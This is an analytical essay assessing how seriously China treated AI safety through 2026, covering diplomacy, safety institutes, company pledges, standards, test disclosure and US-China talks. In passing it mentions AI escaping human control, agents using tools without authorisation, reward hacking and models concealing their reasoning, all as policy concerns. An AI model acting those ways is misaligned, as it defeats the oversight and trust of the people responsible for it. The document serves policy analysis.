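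At the United Nations, China worked mainly on "capacity building", which means helping developing countries to acquire and use AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly passed a Chinese resolution on this, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored, including the United States. China and Zambia then set up a Group of Friends, and representatives of over 70 countries and international organisations attended its second meeting in May 2025. The same month, 37 representatives from 35 developing countries attended a workshop at Tsinghua University. President Xi also promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization, though Concordia AI noted that details were sparse.

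Most of this has little to do with whether advanced models are safe. It probably wins China goodwill, and it could help if China later wants many governments to support a safety agreement. But a workshop for 35 countries does not constrain any Chinese developer, so the best evidence of China's commitment has to come from its own institutions and companies.

### CnAISDA and the company pledge

When Concordia wrote its review of 2024, China had no national AI safety institute. Beijing and Shanghai had created local bodies, but Concordia had seen no news of the Shanghai one since its founding. CnAISDA took on the national role a few weeks later, at least in name. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as important evidence about a fast-changing safety debate, but notes that China increasingly treated AI as a driver of economic growth after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

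The China AI Safety and Development Association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It puts development first and describes a research network rather than an association. "Development and safety" is a common word order in Chinese policy, so it does not imply that the safety work is insincere. But the difference between the names suggests that the founders chose the English one with foreign safety institutes in mind.

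A safety institute is most useful if it can examine models before release and if someone has to act on its findings. CAC already has access to models before release, but uses it mainly to check for forbidden content. CnAISDA, a network of research institutions, has no such access unless the government or the companies grant it. It could still help foreign scientists find Chinese colleagues, and it has had a prominent platform at WAIC, which Premier Li Qiang opened in 2025. But launching it required little of the government, so the launch is only weak evidence of commitment. It would be much stronger evidence if CAC began sending models to CnAISDA's members to be tested for dangerous capabilities.

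In December 2024 AIIA, the government-backed industry alliance, announced that 17 companies had agreed to "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments". They included most of the major Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. The companies promised, among other things, to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" and to advance frontier safety research in areas such as agents and robots. Concordia AI observed that the wording matched international priorities but that the pledge had no timetable.

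Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) provides an outside comparison. The index, from an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all Western, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. Meta and xAI, the other American companies in the index, did no better than the Chinese ones on this measure, and none of the seven scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The index therefore shows a gap between three leading labs and the rest more than a gap between the United States and China.

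Even so, there was little public evidence that the Chinese companies were keeping their promise. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a policy proposal on the forum LessWrong, states that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy and that DeepSeek documented no safety testing before it released the weights of its V3.2 model. If this is right, Zhipu AI also missed an international deadline, because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. A later count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), points the same way. Companies may run tests and keep the results private, but outsiders can't check this and so have little reason to trust the promise.

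### Does China take AI safety seriously?

Tse's article in Time makes the clearest case that China cares about AI safety. Tse wrote it in response to a common argument in Washington that China does not, and that the United States would therefore only lose ground by regulating. As evidence of concern among Chinese leaders, Tse cites a Politburo study session in April 2025 where Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks, and a National Emergency Response Plan that lists AI safety with pandemics and cyberattacks. Tse also cites the assessments before release, the removed products, the new standards and the growth in research. Tse concludes that Chinese leaders regard safety as a prerequisite for progress, and that the United States is missing an opportunity to talk with them. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse discussed what the two countries could work on together, such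 as shared red lines and preparations for emergencies.

China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks foreigners are often wrong to hear "safety" in such statements. Ten of the 17 companies behind the December pledge contributed to the generative AI standards that took effect in November 2025. A set of sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to the standards and written partly by a key body in their drafting, shows what the standards mean by risk. A model should answer that advocacy of human rights can threaten state power, that democratisation in Taiwan is "undermining national unity", that academic research or public art could count as terrorism or extremism, and that bad foreign opinion of China can be a national security risk.

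This is strong evidence about the standards, and it weakens part of Tse's case. The assessments, the removals and at least some of the new standards are largely about content, so they aren't evidence that China takes frontier risks seriously. American readers probably wouldn't guess this from the opening of Tse's article, which lists them alongside frontier safety research as if they all measured the same thing.

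It is weaker evidence about the pledge. Companies that sell chatbots in China have to meet the content rules whatever else they believe, so it is unsurprising that they help write them. A carmaker can help draft an emissions standard and still mean crash safety when it signs a pledge about safety. The pledge's section on frontier research is about agents and robots, so it probably does not refer to censorship. The same goes for the research papers, since a method for detecting deception in a model's reasoning is useful for controlling AI whether or not the model is allowed to discuss Taiwan.

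According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged later in 2025 that general AI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. It also tested coding models for misuse in cyberattacks and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards. In its white paper on arms control, also from later in 2025, the government warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but left out other weapons and cyberattacks.

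Neither document is about political content, so Tse is right that influential Chinese institutions worry about dangers that Western safety researchers would recognise. But they seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about losing control of it, and in 2025 Chinese companies did not yet have to pass a test for either danger before releasing a model.

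## What the 2026 edition found and how it has held up

Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July 2026, three days before WAIC opened in Shanghai, along with an interactive companion website. According to EconoTimes, the report counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The report also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

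The figures cover research. Concordia tracked policy and diplomacy over the same twelve months in its newsletter, and the judgements there are separate from the edition's.

### How much research grew

The increase from 36 papers to 57 is 58%, but two single months are a weak basis for a growth rate. Monthly counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count, which is 6 papers for 36 and between 7 and 8 for 57. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the underlying growth is about 4% to about 140%. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation assumes that papers appear independently, while researchers post them in bunches around conference deadlines.

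Growth may also have been faster than it looks, because one of the deadlines probably inflated the June 2025 count. If a typical month that summer had 28 papers, and April 2026 was also typical, then output doubled.

The comparison with 2024 has a different problem: it sets a single month against a six-month average. In the May 2024 update of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou and colleagues gave an average of nearly 15 papers a month over six months, but the 2026 figure is for April alone, which might have been a good month. Suppose the six months to April 2026 had 40, 42, 45, 38, 48 and 57 papers. The average would be 45, or three times the 2024 figure, while April alone would be almost four times that figure.

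Still, output has almost certainly grown a lot since 2024, because chance alone would almost never produce a rise from 15 or 18 papers a month to 57. The main alternative explanation is that Concordia now counts papers it would once have left out. This remains possible because EconoTimes does not give the counting rule.

Concordia seems to have changed at least one rule, since the number of key groups rose only from 24 in December 2024 to 28 in the 2026 edition. Its database held roughly 260 papers at the end of 2024, and even 25 more a month would have added 450 by the end of June 2026. If papers from any date still counted towards the three that a group needed, the list should have grown by much more than four. Established groups may have written nearly all of the new papers, but it seems more likely that Concordia tightened the rule, for instance by counting only recent work. If so, the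 two figures aren't comparable, and the small increase isn't evidence that the field stopped attracting new groups.

### Who does the research

Universities have 20 of the 28 groups, so companies have at most eight. The number is probably lower, because state-backed institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory presumably have some of those eight.

There also seems to be little research outside established institutions. EconoTimes cites an October 2026 essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, in which Nick Corvino says independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Corvino blames limited philanthropy and a shortage of full-time jobs. Chinese law also makes foreign money hard to use. An overseas non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account.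 Corvino's account is plausible but hard to check, because Chinese donation statistics have a category for scientific research but none for AI safety.

The dominance of universities matters less for the quality of the research than it would in the United States, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A professor in Tianjin can study the internals of a current Chinese model without anyone's permission. The dominance matters more after the research is done, because a professor who finds that a model conceals its reasoning can publish the result but can't delay the next release.

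### Standards for agents and rules for companions

This research can affect companies through standards, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has gained influence in setting them. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. None of the group's five leaders comes from a company. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates information security.

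At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results. Four days later TC260 published six priorities for the year: the safety of AI agents, guardrails for models, services in which AI behaves like a person, the grading of applications by risk, assessments of the maturity of organisations' AI security, and data protection. The list does not include biological misuse or loss of control by name, although a standard for agents could cover part of the latter.

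TC260's 90-page report on agents gives some idea of what such a standard might contain. It deals mainly with near-term problems, such as data leaks, agents that use tools without authorisation, and failures that spread from one system to another. It also recommends limiting agents' autonomy and providing ways for people to intervene. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia interprets these recommendations as a sign of some concern about loss of control. This may be right, but a company would also want both measures to stop a faulty agent from deleting customer records. TC260 proposes eight new standards and wants to prioritise six of them, including one on testing agents, over the next one to two years. Concordia expects a basic security framework to come first.

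The rules on AI companions, which ban virtual partners for minors, moved much faster. Regulators issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, the day after Concordia released its report. China can clearly regulate a new AI product quickly when the harm is visible and the people at risk are children. But emotional dependence on a chatbot is not one of the frontier risks the surveys were set up to track, so the rules are only indirect evidence about those risks. Regulators might not act as quickly on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

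### New tests from the state

CAICT was also expanding its testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's first round of assessments for the year. Companies register, and CAICT tests their systems in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes results. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can stay away, and the published results may make the industry look safer than it is.

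The day before Concordia's report came out, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models. Its concerns include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Both are worth measuring, but a model that avoids both could still help someone plan a cyberattack.

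Official language about loss of control became stronger after the edition appeared. Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at WAIC on 17 July, his first time attending the conference. DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the event, describes the speech as further evidence of how much the government cares about AI. But Xi's attendance is at least as good evidence of interest in AI's economic and diplomatic value as in its dangers.

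TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September under CAC's guidance, is more specific. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology's pace and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. One of the framework's five principles includes preventing loss of control, and a long appendix covers managing risks from agents. Less than a year earlier, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

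The same framework puts promoting innovation first among its aims. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) gives a consistent account, describing Chinese policymakers as largely viewing AI as powerful but governable. Someone with that view can take loss of control seriously as an engineering problem and see no reason to slow down.

The framework is not law, but guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in an interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen also expects companies that follow it to win more trust from users. TC260's technical document of February 2024 was similar guidance that gained force when it became a national standard, but it lost its only sentence on long-term risks in the process.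 The new framework's warnings may also be cut if it becomes a standard.

### What companies publish

The best later evidence on what Chinese companies disclose is a count published in October 2026 by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine developers, which were, according to China Economic Review, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI (Zhipu AI's newer name), MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of the releases (3.6%). For nine of those 31, or about 1% of all the releases, the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result that the firm could match to the model.

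The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. It covers releases since 2021, before ChatGPT, when hardly any developer published such results, and it counts minor releases the same as flagship models. But the record is still poor under generous assumptions. If only 100 of the 857 releases were important enough to need a published safety test, and all 31 results belonged to those 100, 69 of the important models would still have had none, and 91 would have had none by launch. The timing matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after a bad result.

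Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. Registration with the CAC makes it almost certain that they ran private tests of content, but not that they ran private tests for dangerous capabilities.

Observers who went to WAIC had a similar impression. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese frontier labs generally appear to treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. If that is right, the growth in papers is easy to reconcile with the lack of disclosure, because universities write most of the papers while companies decide what to release.

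There were signs of change in the autumn. Concordia AI's newsletter covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking in agents, and restrictions on cyber offence at Kimi, Moonshot's model line. The staged release is the most interesting of these because it gives the developer time to find problems before everyone has the model. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. These changes would barely affect the SemiAnalysis count, because it covers releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026. A count of releases from 2027 alone would be a much better test of whether the companies have changed.

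### Talks with the United States

Concordia's newsletter has held up well on diplomacy. In late 2025, Xi told Donald Trump that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, among other fields. The American side did not acknowledge discussing AI, but Concordia AI suggested that the remark might show Chinese interest in continuing the official dialogue. After Trump visited China on 13–15 May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new AI dialogue. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed this on 19 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

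The agreement was meant to end a two-year gap, but the governments disclosed little about what they would discuss. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the Chinese announcement gave no details of the scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which suggests terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

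The Chinese experts Concordia quoted wanted specific, limited projects. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed technical exchanges on safety tests, exercises based on possible accidents, and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 agreement about human control of nuclear weapons, partly by bringing in Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but warned that China would not accept compliance rules that the United States had written alone. These experts do not speak for the government. They also work on international cooperation, so their optimism is weak evidence of how Chinese companies or the security services saw the talks.

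Bessent had said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have been by about 10 July. In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote that details of the dialogue were still scant. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of producing a useful official dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Thirteen of Kimmel's contacts and their referrals are a tiny sample, but the split is a reason to discount Concordia's optimism a little, because Concordia itself takes part in unofficial dialogues. (It counts 12 of them between China and the West, according to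 Kimmel. Its 2024 figure of eight also included Track 1.5 meetings, so the two may not match exactly.)

The September summit produced somewhat more than Kimmel's former officials might have expected. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government agreed to slow AI development. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and China's foreign ministry had dismissed American companies' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

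The incident channel is close to what Xiao and Cai had asked for in May, and it could prevent one side from mistaking a malfunctioning system for an attack. But it only helps if the other side answers, and Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call when an American defence secretary tried to use an existing crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon incident. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke reports that he did not say what these would be.
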